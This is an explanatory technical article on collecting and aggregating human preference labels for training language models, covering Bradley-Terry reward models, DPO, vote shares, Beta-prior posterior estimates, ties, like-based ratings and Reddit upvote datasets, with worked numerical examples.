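# Combining several human preference labels per comparison: Bayesian aggregation and single pairwise labels

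## Preference comparisons and what one label tells us

Preference data records which of two or more outputs a person judged to be better. Developers use it to train language models and image generators for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or tone. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each output a numerical score in line with the annotators' choices. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The basic unit of this data is a comparison, in which an annotator sees one prompt with two candidate outputs, A and B, and has to choose the better one.

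Usually one annotator compares two outputs, A and B, and the dataset records only that person's choice. Another annotator might have chosen differently. A developer who asks several people about the same comparison can combine their labels into a probability that people prefer A, and this probability sometimes favours the output that a single annotator rejected. The value of one label depends on how it was produced and how training uses it.

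### Collecting a comparison

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the format up to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds. The researchers stored it as a pair of weights, with all the weight on the preferred clip or, for a tie, half on each, and they dropped the incomparable pairs. The format therefore allowed any weight between 0 and 1, but one person's answer could only produce 0, ½ or 1.

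*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Each contractor saw a prompt with four to nine responses and ranked them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36. Because of cost, only one contractor labeled most comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that several labels per example could have shown where contractors disagreed. The 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine responses can't show this, since they all come from the same person. Comparisons from the same ranking were also so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset.

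Annotation screens often collect more than a choice of winner. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, from Anthropic's early work on Claude, and a five-point scale that allows a tie. He says that almost everyone then reduces the answers to a chosen and a rejected output before training. The result is a hard label, a training target with full certainty assigned to one winner.

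### From a label to a reward model

To turn winners into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A \succ B$ means that an annotator chooses A over B, and $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the scores (rewards) of the two outputs. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 0.85 for A gives 0.70, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the demonstrations their labelers wrote scored zero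 on average.

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the reward model under which the recorded winners are most probable. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $y_w$ the recorded winner, $y_l$ the loser, $\phi$ the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $r_\phi$ the score it computes, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

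Suppose the model currently scores A 0.85 higher than B, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.70 that A is preferred. The loss is then −log 0.70, or 0.36, if the label favours A, and −log 0.30, or 1.20, if it favours B. With only a label for A, no finite lead is best, because the loss keeps shrinking towards zero as the lead grows. The rest of the data limits the lead. If outputs like A win 70% of the time across many similar comparisons, the average loss is lowest at a lead of about 0.85. A reward model can therefore learn sensible probabilities from single labels by pooling comparisons it treats as similar. The single label still doesn't show whether this particular pair is easy or contested.

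According to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model assumes that preferences are transitive, that one scalar reward determines them, that only the difference in reward matters, and that choices are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects. These are strong assumptions, and the textbook adds that real data often violates them. The last one matters most for repeated labels, because the formula has no term for the person who answered. *From Approximation to Emergence* defends the model only as a tractable likelihood, not as a claim that human values really are scalar or logistic. Christiano and colleagues modified the model by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 however far apart the scores are.

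### From a label to a language model

In RLHF the finished reward model steers a second round of training, in which developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The policy is the language model in training. It has parameters $\theta$ and gives output $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this round. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized.

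Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. The policy that maximises the expression above for a given reward satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts their rewards, and Bradley-Terry needs nothing but that difference. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO, as the method is known for short:

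$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step makes the recorded winner more probable and the loser less so. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the step is proportional to the probability that the policy's own implicit scores give to the recorded loser. If those scores put A at 0.70, a label for B has weight 0.70 and a label for A has weight 0.30. When seven in ten labels favor A, the opposing updates balance (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7) and the policy stays at 0.70. If the comparison has only one label and it happens to be B, that comparison has no label for A to offset the update toward B.

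### A label as a random draw

The derivation of both losses treats a recorded winner as the outcome of a random process. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as drawing an annotator at random from some population, where each annotator has a personal probability of choosing A. The average of these probabilities over the population is the preference share, $p$. If everyone has a fixed opinion about the pair, each personal probability is 0 or 1, $p$ is the fraction of people who prefer A, and all the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn. If people also waver, some of the randomness comes from their answers. In both cases, a single label favors A with probability $p$.

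Write 1 for a label that names A and 0 for one that names B. Such a label has mean $p$ and variance $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The vote share, the fraction of $m$ collected labels that favour A, is the average of $m$ such draws. If the annotators are independent, its mean is $p$ as well, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{vote share}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

With $p = 0.7$, the standard deviation is 0.46 for one label, 0.26 for three and 0.20 for five. Halving it takes four times as many annotators.

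One can also ask how often the recorded winner is the output that the minority prefers. With $p = 0.7$, a single label names B 30% of the time. A majority of three names B when two or all three annotators do, which has probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3³ = 0.216. For five annotators the same sum comes to 0.163. How much the extra labels help depends heavily on $p$:

| Preference share for A | One label names B | Majority of three names B | Majority of five names B |
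|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

When people are almost evenly split, five labelers are hardly better than one at identifying the majority's choice, but picking the wrong winner also goes against fewer people than it would in a lopsided split. In practice, a few labels per comparison can be enough for a visible gain. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

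The arithmetic assumes that the labels are independent draws from the population of interest. Five answers from one person, or from five people who conferred, don't meet that assumption. A vote share also estimates the preference share of the pool the annotators came from. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, hired through two companies and following the researchers' instructions.

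### Five annotators and one pair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to pay off a student loan early. Response A recommends a course of action in three sentences. Response B goes through the considerations at length and leaves the decision to the user. Five annotators judge the pair, and A wins 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0.

Votes of 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 for A give vote shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The majority label, the winner named by more than half of the annotators, is A in all three cases, so a dataset of hard labels records each one as A chosen and B rejected. Both losses then treat the three cases identically. If the developer had collected a label from only one of the five annotators, picked at random, that label would have been B with probability 40% in the 3–2 case, 20% in the 4–1 case and zero in the unanimous case. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024)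 proposes using the vote share itself as the training target, whereas existing methods assume that preferences are binary and deterministic.

Five votes are still a small sample. If the preference share for A is 0.7, A wins 3–2 in 31% of samples, 4–1 in 36% and 5–0 in 17%, and B wins in the remaining 16%. So a unanimous vote for A is compatible with three people in ten preferring B, and recording a probability of 1.0 would overstate what the developer knows.

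Before tossing a coin, most people would expect its chance of heads to be close to one half, but would allow that it could be higher or lower. A probability distribution that expresses this expectation is called a prior. Five heads in five tosses shift the distribution towards heads without making heads certain, and the shifted distribution is called the posterior. Votes can update a prior about the preference share in the same way, most simply with a Beta distribution.

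### Two things an aggregate can estimate

So far, $p$ has described a population. Much of the older work on combining labels concerns a different quantity. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) describes the goal of aggregation as recovering an item's unknown true label from several noisy annotations, and the output of a probabilistic aggregator as the posterior probability of each possible true label. On this view, each comparison has an unknown correct answer, and an annotator who picks the other output has made a mistake.

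The two quantities diverge as votes accumulate. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge the loan responses and 600 of them prefer A. The estimated preference share is 0.6, and more votes in the same proportion would only make that estimate more precise. Now assume that one response is correct and that each annotator independently picks it 60% of the time. The same votes then make it almost certain that A is correct. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority of a large group of independent voters is almost surely right if each voter is somewhat more often right than wrong. The table above applies to both cases. When one response is correct, the first column is each annotator's reliability and the other columns are the probability of a wrong verdict.

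How to read the labels depends on what the annotators had to judge. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. For objective facts, he thinks a yes-or-no aggregate may be defensible on Condorcet's grounds. For community standards, he recommends the percentage, because the aim is to learn how opinion is spread. If response B gets the loan interest wrong, the number of annotators who missed the error doesn't affect which response is accurate. If the two responses differ only in length and tone, it is hard to see what could make one correct apart from people's preferences. Many comparisons in training data are closer to this second case. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) noted that its queries lacked an unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar.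 Coyne also describes a third role for annotators, in which a representative group has the authority to decide how a system should behave. Its vote then settles the matter, and the choice between a majority and a percentage becomes a question of fairness and legitimacy.

A single model can include both assumptions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives each annotator a personal truth about an item, made up of a shared part and an individual deviation. If every deviation is zero, there is only one truth, and all disagreement comes from noise or difficulty. If the deviations are large, people disagree because they see the item differently. We can't tell these cases apart from the votes on one comparison, since either could produce a 3–2 split.

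The Bradley-Terry model can also be read either way. Li and colleagues argue that the usual way of fitting it implicitly treats differing answers as noisy estimates of a single true preference, but its output is a probability of choice, which can equally be read as a share of people. The target is clearer in aggregation methods, though it differs between them. Averaging the votes on the loan responses counts the two annotators who chose B as 40% of the answer, whereas a crowdsourcing aggregator estimates how likely it is that those two were wrong.

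## Choosing what to ask annotators

So far the five annotators have seen both loan responses side by side and picked one. A developer could instead show them one response at a time and ask for a like, an upvote or a score from 1 to 5. One can also infer preferences from these response-level labels. If an annotator gives A a 4 and B a 3, the inferred preference is for A. But the inferred preference often differs from the one the same person states when comparing the two responses directly.

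### What each answer reveals

A comparison records which of two outputs an annotator prefers, but not how good either one is. An annotator who finds A excellent and B good picks A, and so does one who finds A poor and B worse. Scores distinguish these cases, for example as 5 and 4 versus 2 and 1. But an annotator who gives both outputs a 4 may still prefer one, and the scores don't record that preference. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the usual argument for comparisons, which is that people notice subtler differences and answer more consistently when they choose between two items than when they score one.

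Response-level labels have the advantage of being reusable. Fifty outputs for one prompt form 1,225 pairs, and an annotator who scores each output once has implicitly compared every pair, though some may be tied. Scoring a fifty-first output also compares it with the other fifty. However, these inferred comparisons aren't independent, because one careless score distorts every comparison involving that output.

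### Different thresholds for a like

Whether a response gets a like also depends on how easily the annotator is pleased. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) isolates this effect in a simple model. Every item has a score between 0 and 1, and every user has a personal threshold and likes exactly the items that score above it. All users agree on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes. Even so, a user's likes distinguish two items only if the user's threshold lies between the two scores.

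Suppose response A has a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.7, and users' thresholds for liking a response are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 70% of users like both responses, 20% like neither and 10% like only A. In a direct comparison, any annotator could say that A is better. With likes, five annotators reveal the order only if at least one of them has a threshold between 0.7 and 0.8, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a near-perfect ranking of $n$ items takes on the order of $n^2$ users, whereas sorting algorithms need on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons. For a thousand items, ignoring constant factors, that is a million users against about ten thousand comparisons.

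Real annotators also disagree about how to rank the responses, which makes like rates even harder to interpret. If 80% of people like A and 70% like B, the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. For example, 70% might like both and 20% neither, so that only the remaining 10%, who like A but not B, have shown which response they prefer. The other 90% could all prefer B.

Longer scales don't remove the problem. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Each expert first saw reference paintings for the levels of the scale and could return to them at any time. The experts' individual averages still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s among each expert's scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may come from the paintings, because the experts worked in three panels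 of five and each panel judged a different category.

### Measured agreement

The same experts also compared the paintings in pairs. Each panel judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs of its 50 paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. For each aspect, the experts could answer "A wins", "tie" or "B wins". All five experts gave the same answer for 42.4% of the pairs, but the same score for only 5.7% of the paintings.

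These two percentages greatly exaggerate the advantage of comparisons. Five people who answer at random agree unanimously 1.2% of the time when they have three options and 0.16% of the time when they have five. Differences in strictness also reduce agreement on scores. If one expert gives two paintings a 2 and a 3 and another gives them a 4 and a 5, their scores don't match for either painting, although they agree about which is better.

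Zhao and colleagues therefore converted each expert's scores into outcomes for the same 612 pairs, counting equal scores as a tie, so that both formats had the same three possible answers. Unanimity was 42.4% for direct comparisons and 28.7% for the converted scores, a much smaller gap. This gap may still slightly overstate the advantage of direct comparisons, because a five-point scale produces ties between paintings that an expert could have told apart, and because the experts did all their scoring first and so already knew the paintings when they compared them.

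Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested both separate scores and pairwise choices on 720 instances from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each instance had a conversation and two possible chatbot responses, and was judged by two of 33 students on a graduate computer science course. The same students scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at another time and in a different order, chose A, B or neither and marked how large the difference was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

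| Study and measure | Direct comparisons | Scores converted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: all five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues: at least four of five agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues: Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: both annotators give the same answer | 59% | 54% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: annotators name opposite winners | 19% | 14% |
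| Dsouza and Kovatchev: weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The difference among the students is tiny. They gave the same answer slightly more often in direct comparisons, but they also contradicted each other outright more often, because the converted scores contain more ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev report no evidence for the common belief that comparisons give better data. The advantage of comparisons looks real for expert judgments of paintings but is at best small for chatbot responses.

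More troubling, Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the two formats often gave different results for the same student. Students' direct choices matched their own scores in 60% of cases and gave the opposite winner in 12%. In the rest, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The students also tended to disagree with each other about different instances in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an instance ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two formats' ambiguous instances was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this is chance, because with only two annotators per instance, a second pair of students would also have disagreed about different instances. But pooling the labels from both formats didn't raise agreement, which is evidence against treating a converted score as another vote in a comparison.

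Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had found even more inconsistency in *Peering Through Preferences*. Across 500 comparisons by human annotators, preferences inferred from scores on a seven-point scale differed from direct choices 58% of the time. This figure counts "equal" as an answer, so it includes many cases where only one format gave a tie. The inconsistent pairs tended to be close in quality. In the examples the researchers examined, annotators gave denser responses higher scores but favoured accuracy in direct comparisons. The long loan response might likewise score well on its own but lose when people see it beside the short one.

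The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several outputs. When people compared outputs directly, those picked by the comparison-trained model led the base model's by 11.2 percentage points, and those picked by the score-trained model led by 5.3. When people scored each output separately, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who evaluates in only one format may therefore mistake a match between the training and evaluation formats for an improvement in the model.

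### Using both formats

Scores and comparisons can also serve different purposes in the same project. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, consider how to find the best $k$ items in a large pool with a limited evaluation budget. They treat a thumbs-up as a comparison with an unseen threshold, so both kinds of answer provide evidence about each item's hidden quality. The two kinds can differ in accuracy and cost.

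After every answer, their algorithm estimates how much each possible next question would reduce, per unit of cost, the expected loss from choosing a wrong item or leaving out a right one. The intuition is to begin with thumbs-up ratings, which show roughly where each item stands. Early comparisons would often be wasted, for instance on the two worst items. Once the contenders are known, comparisons become more useful because they can separate items that would all get a thumbs-up.

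An earlier version of the researchers' algorithm asked for too many ratings because it rewarded any reduction in uncertainty. Ratings also reduce uncertainty about the average quality of the pool, which has no bearing on which items are best. The final version corrects for this, and it beat the existing methods in simulation. The researchers also simulated evaluators with differing accuracy and bias, but the algorithm doesn't learn any individual's threshold. Its goal of finding the best items is narrower than that of most preference datasets, which also need comparisons between mediocre outputs.

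### Reddit upvotes as preferences

Public forums offer response-level labels from many people at no annotation cost. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) paired Reddit comments and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 preferences between comments from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It uses a more careful rule based on each comment's score, which is its upvotes minus downvotes, plus one.

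Older comments have had more time to collect votes. Suppose 1,000 readers see an early comment and 3% upvote it, while 400 readers see a later comment and 5% upvote it. The early comment leads by 30 upvotes to 20, although readers like the later one more. Stanford therefore infers a preference in SHP only when the later comment has the higher score, because longer exposure can't explain its lead (SHP documentation, 2023). (One of the selection criteria listed in the documentation reverses the order by mistake.) If the later comment had received 32 upvotes, the pair would qualify, but the scores of 32 and 30 would understate the difference between upvote rates of 8% and 3%.

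The rule makes the direction of the preference more credible, but an upvote is still not a choice between two comments, since a reader may upvote both or see only one. The published score also merges upvotes and downvotes, so a score of 14 could mean 13 upvotes and no downvotes, or 113 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Finally, Reddit shows scores publicly, and Stanford warns that a high score attracts further upvotes, so the upvotes are not independent opinions.

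Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, use comment scores to tell clear preferences from contested ones. In their example, the comments on a post about reducing the sugar in recipes score 101, 15, 14 and 9. They rightly object that a hard label treats 15 against 14 the same as 101 against 9. But their method treats scores of 15 and 14 as if 29 people had chosen between the two comments. Nobody asked the voters to choose between them, and the scores don't show how many voted on both.

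It is also unclear how much the size of a lead matters. Stanford reports that training on fewer pairs with larger score ratios can improve accuracy, and suggests a ratio of two or more. *WorldPM* (2025) grouped pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, by the difference between their scores, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, and found no effect on performance. The two results may be compatible, because Stanford used ratios and tested on Reddit preferences, while *WorldPM* used differences and tested on separate benchmarks. Many users of SHP ignore the size of the lead. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for instance, converts each example into one preferred and one rejected comment.

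### Ties and forced choices

If annotators can't mark a tie, those who see no difference between two responses have to pick one. Suppose two of the five annotators prefer loan response A, one prefers B and two are indifferent. If the indifferent annotators toss a coin, A wins 4–1 with probability ¼ and 3–2 with probability ½, and B wins 3–2 with probability ¼. All five votes look equally meaningful in the dataset, so its users can't tell which two were random.

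With fair coins the forced choice doesn't bias the vote share. It only adds noise. Let $t$ be the share of people who are indifferent and $p$ the preference share when each of them counts half for A. A forced label has variance $p(1-p)$, whereas a label that records ties as ½ has variance

$$p(1-p) - \frac{t}{4}$$

If the population splits like the five annotators, $p$ is 0.6 and $t$ is 0.4, so offering a tie lowers the variance from 0.24 to 0.14. However, indifferent people may not choose between the responses with equal probability. If they pick the response they see first, A's expected vote share is 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when B does. Randomising the order for each annotator removes this bias on average.

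Allowing ties adds another threshold, because annotators differ in how small a difference they ignore. The painting experts' tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7%, and experts with higher rates agreed less with the rest of their panel. Zhao and colleagues suspect that too many ties hide real differences in quality. One compromise is a scale without a midpoint, such as the eight-point scale in Lambert's lecture, where annotators must favor one response but can mark the preference as slight.

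Such answers are only useful if developers keep them. Bansal and colleagues removed every "equal" label before training their comparison-based reward model, arguing that its loss cannot learn from them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama team asked annotators whether the preferred response was significantly, clearly, slightly or marginally better. For Llama 3, the team merged the top two levels and discarded the rest.

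Liu and colleagues propose giving such levels a numerical meaning by telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This makes the label easy to use in training, but annotators then have to predict other people's choices rather than report their own preference. Without that instruction, the strength annotators report may not reflect how many people share the preference. If two responses differ by one typo, almost everyone will find the clean one slightly better. With the loan responses, people who want a recommendation may strongly prefer A, while people who want to decide for themselves strongly prefer B.

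### What to record

A developer who keeps the original answers can reduce them to a winner or a percentage later, but can't recover them from either. For the loan responses, a sufficient record could look like this:

| Annotator | Shown first | Answer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | A | A | much better |
| 02 | B | A | slightly better |
| 03 | A | tie | none |
| 04 | B | B | slightly better |
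| 05 | A | tie | none |

Each annotator's identifier can be a random code, as long as it stays the same across comparisons. It shows whether five votes came from five people, and later makes it possible to estimate each person's reliability. When the data are likes, it also shows who liked A but not B, which can't be recovered from the two totals. Recording individual votes distinguishes a 3–2 split from a unanimous vote. Ties need a different code from skipped questions and from pairs the annotator found impossible to compare. Preference strength should stay in the annotator's original words or scale points, because converting it into numbers requires an assumption that someone may want to change.

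Display order matters here because annotators 03 and 05 both saw A first. If they had been required to choose and had picked the response they saw first, A would have won 4–1. If they had seen B first instead, B would have won 3–2. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the ambiguity of a comparison, each annotator's errors and the effect of display order together, which requires a dataset that records ties, annotator identifiers and display order.

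*Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets with several labels per comparison rarely keep the individual labels. MultiPref keeps them, and for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts gave preferences on a five-point scale. HelpSteer2 publishes averaged scores for each response without annotator identities. In PRISM, each conversation belongs to a single participant, so no two people judge the same item.

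## Turning votes into a probability

After the annotators vote on the loan responses, the developer has vote counts for A and B. A's vote share is 1.0 whether it received one vote out of one or a hundred out of a hundred. A prior makes the estimated probability depend on the number of votes as well as their ratio.

### From prior to posterior

The usual prior for the preference share $p$ is a Beta distribution with two equal parameters, Beta(c, c), whose density is proportional to

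$$p^{c-1}(1-p)^{c-1}$$

for $p$ between 0 and 1. With c = 1 the density is flat, so every share is equally plausible. A larger c concentrates the prior around one half, and a c below 1 moves it towards 0 and 1. The parameters are equal because the names A and B are arbitrary, and swapping them shouldn't change the prior. This only works if chance decides which output is called A. All the painting experts of Zhao and colleagues named A as the winner in more than half of their comparisons (52.8% to 70.0%), so a symmetric prior doesn't suit their labels as recorded.

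Now $v_1$ independent annotators choose A and $v_2$ choose B. For a given $p$, the probability of these votes is proportional to $p^{v_1}(1-p)^{v_2}$. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which gives a posterior density proportional to

$$p^{v_1+c-1}(1-p)^{v_2+c-1}$$

This is again a Beta distribution, with parameters $v_1+c$ and $v_2+c$, so the prior has the same effect as $c$ extra votes for each output. After a 3–2 vote with $c = 1$, the density is $60p^3(1-p)^2$. It peaks at 0.6 but is wide, with 95% of the probability between 0.22 and 0.88.

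The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c}$$

Cho and colleagues use this estimator in place of the hard label as the training target in Vote-based Preference Optimization (VPO). It is the posterior mean, which minimizes the expected squared distance from $p$ under the posterior. They also considered drawing a new value of $p$ from the posterior at every training step, but chose the mean to avoid adding randomness. In their July 2026 journal version, they keep the estimator and also apply it to reward models.

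With c = 1, Cho and colleagues' three examples of 101:9, 15:14 and 14:9 give probabilities of 0.91, 0.516 and 0.6. The estimate for 14:9 is moderate mainly because nine of the 23 votes went to the other comment. The vote share is 0.609, and the prior lowers it by less than 0.01. Cho and colleagues instead explain the moderate value by saying that so few votes don't provide enough evidence.

### The preference share and the majority

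One can also ask how probable it is that most people prefer A. The answer is the part of the posterior that lies above one half:

$$P\left(p > \tfrac12 \mid v_1, v_2\right) = \int_{1/2}^{1} \text{Beta}(p;\, v_1+c,\, v_2+c)\, dp$$

With c = 1, this equals the probability that $v_1+v_2+1$ tosses of a fair coin produce at most $v_1$ heads. For a 3–2 vote, six tosses give at most three heads in 42 of 64 equally likely outcomes, a probability of 0.656.

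| Votes for A and B | Vote share | Posterior mean | Probability that most people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 3–2 | 0.600 | 0.571 | 0.656 |
| 4–1 | 0.800 | 0.714 | 0.891 |
| 5–0 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.984 |
| 15–14 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.572 |
| 14–9 | 0.609 | 0.600 | 0.846 |
| 600–400 | 0.600 | 0.600 | above 0.999 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse because both are probabilities and both favour the same output. They diverge as votes accumulate. The estimated share is 0.6 after a 14–9 vote and after a 600–400 vote, but the larger vote leaves almost no doubt about which side has the majority.

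The posterior mean is also the probability that the next annotator will choose A. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that same probability, so the posterior mean is the natural training target. The probability that a majority prefers A is more useful for decisions, such as which output to declare the winner or whether to pay for another vote. If a developer used it as a training target, the 600–400 comparison would have a target of almost 1, and the reward model would learn to predict that hardly anyone prefers B. A developer who instead mistook the posterior mean of 0.6 for weak confidence in the winner might buy more votes, even though the existing 1,000 already make a majority for A almost certain.

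Other formulas are in use too. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares several ways of turning votes into probabilities, including the plain vote share and the softmax of the vote counts. For two outputs, the softmax is

$$\frac{e^{v_1}}{e^{v_1}+e^{v_2}} = \sigma(v_1 - v_2)$$

Unlike the vote share, this formula gives a response with no votes a nonzero probability. But it depends only on the difference between the counts, so 1–0, 3–2 and 15–14 all give 0.73, and both 5–0 and 14–9 give 0.993. These values make little sense as estimates of the share of people who prefer a response. They are correct if one response is the right answer and each annotator independently picks it 73% of the time, which is the assumption behind a crowdsourcing aggregator with a fixed reliability.

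### Comparisons with equal numbers of votes

When every comparison has the same number of votes $n$, the prior does much less than one might expect. Writing $s$ for the vote share $v_1/n$, the posterior mean becomes

$$\hat p = \frac12 + \frac{n}{n+2c}\left(s - \frac12\right)$$

The factor $n/(n+2c)$ is the same for every comparison. With five votes and c = 1 it is 5/7, so each vote share keeps five sevenths of its distance from one half. Shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 become 0.571, 0.714 and 0.857. Estimates above one half stay above it, and the order of the comparisons from most contested to clearest doesn't change.

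If a single label names B and five votes favour A, the extra votes cause the reversal, and a simple majority vote would give the same result. The symmetric prior can't change the winner when the vote counts differ, because $v_1+c$ exceeds $v_2+c$ exactly when $v_1$ exceeds $v_2$. But it can change which comparison looks clearer. For example, a 3–0 vote has a higher vote share than a 9–1 vote but a lower posterior mean (0.80 against 0.83). An aggregate names a different winner from the majority only if the prior favours one output or some annotators count for more than others.

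The pull towards one half can also make the estimate worse. Li and colleagues prove that the vote share is right on average. The posterior mean is biased towards one half but varies less. If the true preference share is 0.7, the typical (root-mean-square) error with five votes is 0.20 for the vote share and 0.16 for the posterior mean with c = 1. If the true share is 0.95, the errors are 0.10 and 0.15, so the vote share is the better estimate. Whether the prior helps therefore depends on how many of the comparisons in a dataset are nearly unanimous.

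The derivation allows only two answers, so ties need a rule as well. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, two votes for A, one for B and two ties become 3–2, which gives an estimate of 0.571. The mean is reasonable, but the posterior is wider than it should be, because recorded ties are less noisy than forced choices.

### Converting likes into a preference

With response-level labels, users judge each response separately, so there are no votes on the comparison itself. Suppose four of five users like response A and three of five like response B. Let $a$ and $b$ be the like rates of A and B, meaning the share of the population that would like each response. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(5, 2) for $a$ and Beta(4, 3) for $b$, with means 5/7 and 4/7.

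The probability that A has the higher like rate is

$$P(a > b) = \int_0^1 30\,a^4(1-a)\,F_b(a)\,da = \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.727$$

where $30a^4(1-a)$ is the posterior density of $a$, and $F_b(a)$ is the probability that $b$ is smaller than $a$. Like the probability of a majority, this number approaches 0 or 1 as labels accumulate, even if the two rates are close.

For an estimate of what people would choose, one can look at users who like exactly one response, since their likes do imply a preference. If likes are independent, a new user likes only A with probability 5/7 × 3/7, and only B with probability 2/7 × 4/7. Among users who like exactly one response, the probability that it is A is therefore

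$$\frac{\frac57\cdot\frac37}{\frac57\cdot\frac37+\frac27\cdot\frac47} = \frac{15}{23} \approx 0.652$$

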